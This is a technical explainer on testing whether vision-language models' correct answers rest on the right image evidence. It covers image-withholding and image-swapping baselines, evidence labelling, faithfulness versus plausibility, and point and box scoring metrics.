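# Testing whether a vision-language model's correct answers rest on the right part of the image

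## What a grounding grade measures that an accuracy score does not

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text and produces text. Evaluators usually test one with visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers questions about images. They compare its answers with reference answers, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. Grounding is whether an answer rests on the part of the image that shows it, and a model can do well on accuracy and badly on grounding, or the reverse.

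Take a photograph of a baseball game. A fielder near the front wears a brown glove, a catcher far behind him wears a brown mitt, and the question is "What colour is the fielder's glove?" The correct answer is "brown". The evidence region, meaning the part of the image that people mark as showing what one needs to answer, is the fielder's glove. Suppose the evaluator asks the model for a box around its evidence as well as for an answer. There are then four possible outcomes:

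| | Box on the fielder's glove | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer: "brown"** | Right answer, right evidence | Right answer, wrong evidence (the box is on the bat, say) |
| **Answer: "black"** | Wrong answer, right evidence (the model found the glove and got its colour wrong) | Both wrong (the model boxed the fielder's black shoes and gave their colour) |

An accuracy score counts every correct answer, whether or not it rests on the right part of the image. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many of their correct answers are grounded. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering, and treated the crop as the model's evidence. On questions about fine visual detail, Qwen3-VL-32B was 81% accurate and DeepEyes 79%. But Qwen3-VL-32B gave a correct answer with a crop that missed the relevant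 part of the image on 9% of the questions, while DeepEyes, which cropped every time, did so on 38%.

The bottom row is also useful, mostly to whoever has to fix the model, because a model that finds the glove but gets its colour wrong needs a different fix from one that draws its box around the shoes.

Scoring answers and evidence separately does not show how often both are right on the same item. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged whether each model's written reasoning put the lesion in the right place. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 142 of 198 image questions correctly and located the lesion correctly on 178. Given only those totals, anywhere from 0 to 20 of the right answers could have had a wrong location. Finding the actual number requires checking answer and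 location together for each item. A joint score is based on this check and credits an item only (or mainly) when answer and evidence are both right. *VISTAQA* (2026), which presents a benchmark built for joint scoring, criticizes earlier benchmarks for grading either the answer or the location in isolation.

### How a model can be right without the evidence

A VLM's vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a "visual token". Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector at the glove's position may carry something about the surrounding grass, and the grass vectors something about the glove. A projection step then converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. As Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, set out, the model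 joins the converted tokens to those of the question, and a decoder produces the answer from the combined sequence one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid V, Q) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid V, Q, y_{<t})$$

Here $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $Q$ for the question, $y_t$ for the next token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far. In most current VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question and can depend only on what precedes them. They therefore contain only information from the image, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, and are the same whatever the question is. The decoder can pick out the glove only later, while it processes the question and the answer, and nothing in the formula forces it to do so. A high probability for "brown" can come from the glove's part of $V$, from some other part of $V$, or from $Q$ alone.

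The route through $Q$ is the language prior, the tendency to give the answer that the wording and general knowledge make likely, whatever the image shows. Most baseball gloves are brown. If 95 of 100 test photographs show a brown glove, a model that always answers "brown" scores 95% and fails on the five photographs where it needed to look at the glove. The prior usually goes unnoticed because it agrees with the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) exposed it with altered pictures, including animals with three legs, for which models gave wrong counts that fit what they had memorised. The same habit would have produced a correct answer for an ordinary dog.

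A model can also answer correctly from scene context, which does come from the image. A baseball diamond, a bat and a man in uniform make a glove likely, even if the model doesn't use the part of the image showing the glove. Lan and colleagues give an example in which a model still reports a baseball glove after they black it out.

An accuracy score also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right, for an accuracy of 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers will be a guess. With yes-or-no questions, the accuracy rises to 80% and a quarter of the correct answers are guesses. Chance also complicates the tests meant to detect lucky guesses. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer after the image is removed by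 coincidence if there were few answers to choose from.

In 2017 Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on an early VQA dataset could often answer from the question text alone, and in 2018 Agrawal and colleagues showed that such models did badly when the usual pairing of questions and answers changed. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, trace the problem from that work to current models. Early attempts to measure grounding mostly relied on the models' internal attention weights or on gradients. Over the same period, researchers also developed tests that change the image and check how the answer changes.

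### Three questions that "grounding" blurs

People use the word "grounding" for at least three abilities, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

A grounding grade can measure whether the model is able to locate the evidence. The direct test is to ask it a question such as "Where is the fielder's glove?" An indirect test uses a heatmap, which scores each part of the image and is supposed to show what mattered to the output. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the evidence region. However, a model can locate the evidence without using it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several VLMs gave more attention to the evidence region than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) likewise found the relevant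 visual information inside models whose final answer followed the language bias instead.

The version of grounding in the table above tests whether the model reports the right evidence. The model names a region along with its answer, and the evaluator compares that region with the evidence region, typically by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. This test is easy to run and works on models whose internals are closed to outsiders. However, the same decoder produces both the region and the answer, so both are subject to the same shortcuts. A model could learn to put boxes on gloves when asked about gloves and still take the colour from its prior rather than the image. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits scenes into layers and asks models to cite the ones that support their answer, but it states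 that the cited layers need not reflect the model's internal reasoning. *Learning to Look* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing VLMs fail to identify which part of an image was available to them, which gives some reason to check their reports of which part they used.

A grounding grade can measure whether the answer depends on the evidence, which an evaluator tests by changing the image. The evaluator can mask the glove with a fill or a blur and check whether the answer changes, or recolour the glove black and check whether the answer becomes "black". Removing the whole image, as no-image baselines do, can show that the model uses the picture, but the model may be relying on the grass and the uniforms. *Evidence-RL* (2026) separates this general dependence on the image from dependence on the evidence by comparing the effect of neutralising the evidence region with the effect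 of neutralising regions of similar size elsewhere.

The columns of the four-outcome table therefore need a label saying which of these tests decided that the evidence was "right". *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) also tabulates grounding against correctness, but its columns record what happens to the answer when the model receives only the relevant objects or only the irrelevant ones. A model's answer to a question could fall in the top left cell of one table and the top right cell of the other without contradiction.

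### Plausibility and faithfulness

Research on explaining AI models distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions, written for language systems. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a VLM and an image, plausibility becomes agreement between the model's apparent evidence (a reported region or a heatmap) and what people mark as evidence. Faithfulness becomes agreement between that apparent evidence and what caused the answer.

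There are three regions to compare: the one people marked, the one the model presents, and the one the answer depended on. Plausibility compares the presented region with the marked one. Faithfulness compares the presented region with the one the answer depended on. Dependence on the evidence compares the marked region with the one the answer depended on, and does not use the region the model presents.

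In the baseball example, the model answers "brown" and draws a box around the fielder's glove. The evaluator paints over the glove, then over the rest of the image, and the model still answers "brown" each time. The box was plausible but unfaithful, because the answer came from the model's prior.

Now suppose the model answers "brown" and boxes the catcher's mitt. Hiding the fielder's glove doesn't change the answer, but recolouring the mitt black changes it to "black". This box is faithful because it shows what the answer depended on, but implausible because the question was about the fielder. It is much more useful than the other box for debugging the model, but it would score zero when compared with the marked region.

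A model can also use the right evidence but mark the wrong part of the image, as when its answer depends on the fielder's glove but it draws the box around his face.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Any score based on human judgement or human labels therefore measures plausibility. This includes IoU against a box drawn by an annotator, however precise the box. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up. The practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of task.

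They worry most about high plausibility with low faithfulness, because it can lead people to trust the model more than they should. The same worry applies to explanations in words. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited the things that VLMs cited in their explanations and found substantial gaps between what the explanations cited and what affected the answers.

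### Where the image decides

Where a model looks to get a correct answer matters when people consult the image because it might differ from what they would expect. For some other uses, a correct answer is enough. Someone sorting holiday photographs, for example, loses little if the model infers a baseball glove from the baseball diamond without looking at the glove.

Radiology is the obvious case, since a patient has a scan to find out what the typical patient's history would not reveal. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which more than a third of the correct answers that OpenAI's older GPT-4V gave on clinical image challenges came with a flawed rationale. In the paper's own audit of chest X-ray systems, confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region a radiologist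 had marked, so a clinician could not have used confidence to identify the answers that rested on the finding.

A model can give the right value from a document but read it from the wrong place. On an invoice without tax, the subtotal equals the total, so a model that reads the subtotal will pass every such test and fail on the first invoice with tax. In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of this kind in answers about scientific figures by checking the facts each answer cited. Across 15 models, between 8% and 57% of the correct answers contained an explicit factual error about the evidence. The exact rates should be read with some caution, because the 15 included none of the current flagship models and another AI model did the grading. The change in ranking is perhaps more informative. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini on answers alone (72.1% to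 71.3%), but lower when the supporting facts also had to be right (57.4% to 62.6%).

A driving model asked whether the light for the car's own lane is green could answer from the next lane's light or from the movement of other cars, and it would be right at most junctions most of the time. It would be wrong when the next lane has a green arrow and the car's own lane has a red light, or when the other cars are running the red. But if a lorry hides the light, a sensible driver also judges by the traffic, so a grade that penalised the model for doing so would be using the wrong evidence region.

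## Choosing questions that need the image and marking the evidence

Before testing a model's grounding, an evaluator needs questions that the model cannot answer without the image and an evidence region for each one.

Evaluators look for unsuitable questions by running baselines that withhold the image or replace it:

| Baseline | What the model gets with "What colour is the fielder's glove?" | Where a correct "brown" could come from |
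|---|---|---|
| No image | Nothing, or a blank picture | The language prior or luck |
| Wrong image | A photograph of another game | The prior, luck, or a brown glove in the other photograph |
| Caption only | A written description of the right photograph | The prior, luck or the description |

### Asking without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, ran the no-image baseline on four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3) and six benchmarks. They left out the images or video frames, kept the prompts as they were, and calculated how much of its accuracy each model retained:

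$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}}} \times 100\%$$

Without the images, the models retained 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and more than half in every pairing of model and benchmark. Some of that is due to chance, which the mirage score doesn't correct for. For example, the VQA-RAD benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would still get about 50% right, for a mirage score of 67%.

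The wording of the blind prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 categories and better in 5. An evaluator who filters questions by asking a model to guess will therefore miss some that it can answer without the image. This may help explain why three of the models still scored 45–50% on MMMU-Pro without images, although its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

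Benchmarks can also contain clues that a person reading the questions would probably miss. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers, but no images, from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. On the held-out test, it beat all the large multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The B-Clean method deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA.

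That is probably too strict for multiple-choice questions. If three models guess independently and at random on four-option questions, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions ($1 - 0.75^3$). GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro, which had four options per question in this study, correctly without images. If it guessed at random on every question it could not otherwise answer, it got about 31% of all questions right without guessing and the other 17% by chance.

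The deletions also skew what remains. Without the image, every model got every surviving question wrong, so a model that relies even slightly on its prior can score below chance. This may partly explain why accuracy on the cleaned MicroVQA fell to 15–23% even with the images, when random guessing among five options would score 20%. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and use them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

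A less strict filter would repeat the blind run with the options in a new order each time and remove a question only if the model gets it right in every run. With four options and three runs, random guessing would remove one question in 64.

Free-form answers leave less room for luck. Singla and colleagues took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It worked from the original question, from simpler sub-questions, from both, or from the image alone. Six small open-weight models scored only about 1–9% without the images. (The larger models did not take the blind test, so the contrast with *MIRAGE* may owe something to the models as well as to the format.)

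The original questions, however, had already passed, with the same six models scoring 5–9% without the image and 40–69% with it. The rewriting seems mainly to have made the questions harder, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74% on the originals to 36% on the questions it had written from the image alone. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of the reference answers in that version, compared with 12–22% in the other three. If a model writes the questions, people will need to check the answers.

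How much the image contributes also depends on the subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image, but adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across ten domains.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, found a similar spread across nine benchmarks with eight open-weight models. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, average accuracy was 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. On RefCOCO, where the model describes a marked region, the figures were 73.5% and 1.6%. They also ran a caption-only baseline, using descriptions by another model, InternVL3-14B. To measure what a model loses when it gets the caption in place of the image, they used

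$$\text{Caption Substitution} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{caption}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}}}$$

A score near zero means the model did about as well with the caption as with the image. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption.

A question that a model can answer from a caption may still need the image, since the caption's information came from the image. But it is less useful for a grounding test, because a general impression of the scene may be enough to answer it. The caption baseline also depends on the captioner. In one example, InternVL3-14B described a half-hidden yellow cube as apparently cylindrical or rounded, and the model that read this caption answered "a cylinder". With a different caption, it might have answered correctly.

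### Swapping in a wrong image

A model may notice that there is no image and decline to answer, which leaves the evaluator with nothing to compare. A wrong image keeps the input in its usual form. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One was the original model, one had further training on medical text, and one had further training on medical images with text. Each version answered every question with the real image, with a plain grey one, and with an image drawn at random from the same benchmark ("shuffled"). Two of their measures are

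$$\text{VRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad \text{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

where $a$ is the model's answer. The visual reliance score (VRS) is the accuracy lost when the image is wrong, and image sensitivity (IS) is the share of answers that change, whether or not they were correct. On VQA-RAD, the two measures disagreed:

| Version of the model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | VRS (points) | IS |
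|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 9 | 43% |
| Trained on text | 63% | 51% | 49% | 14 | 42% |
| Trained on images and text | 63% | 44% | 46% | 17 | 29% |

The version trained on images lost the most accuracy with a wrong image but changed the fewest answers. An unchanged answer does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the image, although Zafar and colleagues interpret it that way. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads both correctly will say "yes" twice. The samples are also small. On the pathology benchmark PathVQA, the version trained on text did 9 points better with wrong images than with right ones, but the 95% confidence interval for its VRS ran from −21 to +5 points, so this may well be noise.

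In their chest radiography audit, Lotfinia and colleagues avoid the problem of the two normal livers by choosing each replacement image according to its correct answer. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open-weight systems, five of them VLMs. For questions about whether the X-ray showed a particular finding, they swapped in another patient's X-ray, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. They then measured how often each system changed its answer on the questions it had originally answered correctly. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its answers when the correct answer flipped and 25.7% when it stayed the same, and its score is the difference, 22.7 points. A system that gives the same answer to every X-ray scores zero.

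Three of the five VLMs passed this test, though they still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray required the opposite answer. LLaVA-Med-7B failed because it answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B failed because it changed its correct answers about as often when the finding stayed the same (13.6%) as when it flipped (15.0%), so it was responding to the image but not to the finding. A test that shuffled the images at random would have counted those changes as sensitivity to the image.

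A wrong image can also be too easy to tell from the right one. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore includes "hard negatives", images that a model could confuse with the real one, and measures how much accuracy falls when they replace it. For the glove question, a hard negative would show a similar fielder with a black glove rather than something easy to rule out, such as a kitchen.

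The audit also offers an alternative to deleting questions, which is to ask the same question about X-rays with and without the finding. For each of 13 findings, the set had 50 X-rays of each kind. A blind model, which sees no X-rays, receives the same prompt for all 100, so it can do no better than chance. By contrast, on the 452 questions for which radiologists had boxed the finding, a blind language model scored 91.8%, because the finding was always present and the model usually said "yes". It scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of two of the VLMs. On the 1,976 questions that needed the image, the best VLM, Gemma-4-26B, beat the blind model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases).

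When there are images for both answers to a question, this kind of balancing seems better than filtering because it removes the blind model's advantage and keeps the ordinary questions.

The evaluator should also check that people can answer the questions from the image. In the audit, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The X-rays therefore held more usable information than the systems extracted.

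### What a correct blind answer leaves open

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as someone who knows that most baseball gloves are brown will still look at the glove in a photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the image contributed to it, and calls its comparison of answers with and without the image a "behavioral proxy". Asadi and colleagues likewise do not claim that models never use images.

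Questions that a model can answer without the image count neither for nor against its grounding. Tagging them is better than deleting them, because they may be a large share of what people ask in practice, and a later test that changes the image can still show whether the model used it. Even when a model needs the image to answer a question, the answer may not be grounded, because the model may have used the wrong part of the image.

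### Ways to mark the evidence

Usually, a person who knows the question and the answer draws a box around the evidence. This is quick for an object such as a glove, but X-rays are expensive to mark because they need a radiologist. A box also includes some background, and two people may disagree about where the evidence ends.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) instead had online workers reveal the evidence. The workers saw a question with a blurred picture and rubbed the parts they needed with the mouse to sharpen them. When they did not know the answer, they sometimes stopped too soon, for instance after finding two of three players. The researchers therefore tried showing the answer as well and asking the workers to sharpen as little as possible. A separate group then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures,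 compared with 80.0% from the originals. The dataset, VQA-HAT, has maps for about 60,000 pairs of questions and images.

To compare these maps with a model's attention, Das and colleagues scaled both to a grid of 14 × 14 cells, ranked the 196 cells of each map by attention, and calculated the correlation between the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

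Here $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of cell $i$ in the two maps, and $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ are the average ranks. The result is 1 if both maps rank the cells in the same order and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. Because only the order counts, concentrating attention more sharply on the same cells does not raise a model's score.

The best model of the time scored 0.26. Maps made by different people for the same question agreed at only 0.62, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer scored higher than the model, at 0.50. Its maps favour the centre of the picture, and people's questions do too. When the researchers dropped the human maps that correlated positively with a central blob, the program fell to −0.06 and the best VQA model scored 0.11. These models are long obsolete, but centre bias can still distort such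 comparisons, so anyone who compares a model's regions with human ones should also report how well a region in the middle of the picture does.

For large datasets, a model can mark the evidence. A detector or a VLM receives the question and returns a box, and a segmentation model can then trace the object inside it. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, object that many such labels show what is in the image rather than what the question depends on. A detector looking for "glove" may well return the catcher's mitt. The test can also become circular, since testing Qwen3-VL against boxes drawn by Qwen3-VL would partly measure its agreement with itself.

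Jojic and colleagues propose finding the region by experiment:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, about seven per image.
2. A VLM acting as judge suggests what should and shouldn't appear in an object's place to make the correct answer false, and an image generator repaints that part.
3. The judge answers again. The object's importance is the drop in support for the correct answer, $SC(A \mid Q, C, I) - SC(A \mid Q, C, I_i)$. $SC$ is how consistently the judge gives the correct answer $A$ to question $Q$ with options $C$, $I$ is the original image and $I_i$ is the image with object $i$ repainted.
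4. The search keeps the most important object and repeats until no remaining object lowers the support.
5. Another judge runs the same search. The label is the area that both judges selected, provided that repainting it changes both their answers.

Repainting one object at a time produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 NaturalBench samples. The judges may have been able to answer some of the other 60% or so from their priors. Other images may have had two regions that each showed the answer, so repainting only one would not have changed the judges' answers.

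These labels record which parts of the image two models (Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) depended on. If both models relied on the catcher's mitt for the colour, the label would mark the mitt. Jojic and colleagues say their labels are not a replacement for human ones. They made them for training, and theirs were the only automatic labels that consistently gave better results than training without labels. For grading, people should decide what counts as evidence, and perturbation is more useful for checking their decisions. If it finds an important region that the annotator left out, the model may be taking a shortcut, or the annotator may have missed something.

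### Questions that do not fit in one box

An invoice may show the total at both the top and the bottom, and either is enough to answer a question about it. A question about how many players are on the field needs every player. A single list of boxes doesn't show whether one box is enough or all are needed, so the label should be a list of alternative sets, such as {top total} or {bottom total} for the invoice and {player 1, player 2, player 3} for the count. A model has the right evidence if it covers every box in at least one set.

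A test can be misleading if it leaves out one of the regions that could support the answer. In the chest radiography audit, 88 pairs of X-ray and finding had two or more boxes. When the researchers hid one box to see whether the answer changed, the others stayed visible, so a model could keep its answer based on the evidence in those boxes.

When the question asks for a count, the rest of the field is also evidence. The answer is "three" partly because there is no fourth player elsewhere. The same is true of any correct "no". If an X-ray shows no fluid around the lungs, there is nothing to draw a box around, and the evidence is the normal appearance of every place where fluid would collect. This is why the answer to all 452 boxed questions in the audit was "yes".

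Correct "no" answers are also hard to test by removing the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that had passed the swap test said "no" whenever they answered. If "no" was also correct for the original X-ray, the test would count that answer as unchanged, even though these models did use real X-rays. For such questions, the evaluator can mark the whole area a careful person would search, or skip region scores and add the missing object to see whether the answer becomes "yes".

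Das and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty. If the cat in a picture is enough to answer "What animal is this?", so is any larger region that includes the cat. There is no clear smallest region either, since people would still recognise the cat with some of its pixels blacked out. They leave open what unit would work better than pixels, though whole objects are the obvious candidate.

### When the minimal evidence is not enough

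Teja and colleagues used objects as the unit of evidence in their benchmark, Layered-VQA. Each scene is a stack of full-size transparent layers, one for the background and one for each object in its original position. Together, the layers reproduce the original picture exactly. The researchers kept 93 of 200 candidate scenes and wrote 300 questions about them. For each question, one annotator listed the layers that support the answer and the smallest set from which a person could still work it out. Another annotator checked the lists, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. A question can have several minimal sets if each is sufficient by itself. Every question has at least one distractor layer, which the answer doesn't need.

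If the minimal set really contained everything necessary, a model should do at least as well with it as with the whole scene. The average accuracy of 11 open-weight models shows otherwise:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole scene | 60.4% |
| The whole scene and every layer separately | 58.7% |
| Only the minimal layers, separately | 45.5% |
| Every layer separately, without the whole scene | 41.7% |

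All 11 models did worse with the minimal layers than with the whole scene, as did the two proprietary models, although Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 3 points. The open-weight models' accuracy on counting questions fell from 64% to 34%. Accuracy fell by an average of 23 points on questions about relations between objects and by 8 points on questions about a single object.

Missing context does not explain the drop in accuracy very well. Supplying every layer restores all the content of the scene, yet accuracy is lower still. The questions whose minimal set included the background also lost slightly more than the rest (17 points against 14). Teja and colleagues conclude that the models lack the assembled picture, which shows how the objects relate to one another.

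That may be right, but their design doesn't include a condition with the minimal layers pasted together on one canvas, which would help to settle it. A model that has to count dogs may instead receive each dog as a separate image, which is a strange task. The loss on counting questions therefore probably reflects the difficulty of combining images as much as any problem with the evidence. The 8 points lost on questions about one object may be closer to the effect of showing a model the evidence without its surroundings.

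Even so, the result challenges the idea of a single correct region. The annotators chose layers that were enough for a person but often not enough for a model. The glove question shows how this can happen even when the model's grounding is sound. The fielder's glove decides the answer, because recolouring it changes what is correct. But a tight crop of the glove doesn't show whose it is, so a model that also uses the fielder's body and position to tell him from the catcher is doing what the question requires.

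It therefore makes sense to mark, for each question, both the part of the image that decides the answer and the surroundings that a model may need to identify or interpret that part. A reported box should cover the glove. A test that shows the model only the evidence should also include the fielder, or models will fail because they lack information needed to answer the question.

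## Scoring the region a model reports, alone and together with its answer

An evaluator needs the model to report its evidence region in a form that a program can read, so the prompt should specify the format of the reply. For a box, the model usually gives the coordinates of two opposite corners. For Layered-VQA, where the evidence is a set of numbered layers, Teja and colleagues asked for four lines: a short answer, the numbers of the layers in the smallest set that supports it, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence on what each layer contributed. The evaluator also has to decide how to score replies the program can't read. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about pages from scientific papers, left such replies out of the average IoU but counted them as failures when scoring against a threshold. The choice matters for a model like GLM-4.6V-Flash, which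 gave valid boxes only 78% of the time.

Most VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text, digit by digit. In *MolmoPoint*, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that selects a location in the image instead. It chooses one visual token, which covers 28 × 28 pixels, then one of the four smaller patches inside it, then one of nine positions inside that patch. The chosen point is accurate to about 5 pixels and takes three tokens instead of eight, and the model does not have to learn a coordinate system.

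### Scoring points and boxes

A point is a hit if it falls inside the mask of the evidence object, or inside its box if there is no mask. There is no partial credit, and a hit doesn't show whether the model knows how far the evidence extends. *GroundingPI*, a 2026 paper on a model for robots, likewise describes its point scores as measuring correct points rather than the quality of box boundaries.

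If the evidence has several parts, the evaluator needs a rule for pairing points with objects. Both *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) and *PinGround* (2026) let each object count for at most one point. Suppose three players are on the field and the model gives four points: two on the first player, one on the second and one on the grass. Two of the four points count, so precision is 50%. The model found two of the three players, so recall is 67%. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

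$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

Without the pairing rule, the second point on the first player would have counted as another hit.

For a box, the usual score is IoU. Say the marked box around the fielder's glove measures 100 × 100 pixels, and the model's box is the same size but lies 25 pixels too far to the right and 25 pixels too low. The two overlap in a square of 75 × 75 pixels:

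$$\text{IoU} = \frac{75 \times 75}{10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 75 \times 75} = \frac{5{,}625}{14{,}375} \approx 0.39$$

Evaluators often require an IoU of at least 0.5, so this box fails, although anyone looking at it on the photograph could tell which glove the model had found. If the glove filled 400 × 400 pixels, the same 25-pixel error would give an IoU of 0.78. A fixed threshold is therefore much harder to meet when the evidence covers a small area. IoU for masks is calculated the same way, using the pixels in each mask.

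IoU also gives the same score to quite different mistakes:

| Box the model reports | IoU | Share of the box that is on the evidence | Share of the evidence that the box covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, 25 pixels off each way | 0.39 | 56% | 56% |
| Half the width and height, inside the marked box | 0.25 | 100% | 25% |
| Twice the width and height, around the marked box | 0.25 | 25% | 100% |

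The middle column is intersection over prediction (IoP), which does not penalize a box for being too small, so it suits a person who wants to know where on the page to look. A program that crops the box and reads what is inside needs the last column. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models locate things on computer screens, uses both measures. A box passes only if it covers at least 90% of the target and at least 70% of the box lies on the target. Any box that passes has an IoU of at least 0.65.

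With several boxes, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total IoU. Yu and colleagues and *VISTAQA* then divide that total by the number of reported regions or the number of marked ones, whichever is larger:

$$m = \frac{\text{IoU}_1 + \text{IoU}_2 + \dots + \text{IoU}_k}{\max(n_{\text{reported}},\; n_{\text{marked}})}$$

Here $k$ is the number of pairs, $\text{IoU}_1$ to $\text{IoU}_k$ are their overlaps, and $n_{\text{reported}}$ and $n_{\text{marked}}$ are the numbers of reported and marked regions. The division is meant to penalise both missing and surplus regions, but a surplus region can go unpenalised when the model has missed another. If the model boxes two of the three players with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, it scores $1.5 / 3 = 0.5$. If it also boxes the umpire, it still scores 0.5, because the larger of the two region counts remains three, whereas F1 at a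 threshold of 0.5 would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. F1 therefore seems the better choice for counting questions, where a model that misses one player and boxes an umpire can reach the right total by luck.

If the label lists alternative sets of evidence, such as the two places on an invoice that show the total, the evaluator should score the reply against each set and keep the best score.

### How well current models point

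Point-Bench is a common test of pointing. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes its five categories: finding the object for a task ("point to the object you would use to open the bottle"), spatial relations, visual reasoning, counting, and "steerability", where the model starts from a reference point and follows a direction or other cue. In results Clark and colleagues compiled in March 2026, people scored 89.1%, their own MolmoPoint-8B 70.7%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.8%. MolmoPoint-8B came close to people at finding the object for a task (85.9% versus 92.3%) but not at steerability (39.0% versus 86.3%).

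*PointRL* (2026) rewarded small models for points that matched the annotations, which raised Qwen3.5-2B's score on Point-Bench from 25.3% to 56.8%. A low pointing score may therefore come as much from a lack of training in pointing as from poor vision.

Referring benchmarks test whether a model can locate something from a description, such as "the man in the red cap". The best specialised models now do this well in ordinary photographs. *GroundingPI* reports F1 scores of about 90% on RefCOCOg and 89% on HumanRef. Crowded scenes are harder. On five benchmarks that include such scenes, *PinGround* averaged 68.5% when the centres of its boxes were used as points, while models trained to give points averaged 70.9%. The small difference suggests that an evaluator can usually use a box's centre when a test requires a point, though the centre of a box around a ring or a bent arm may lie outside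 the object.

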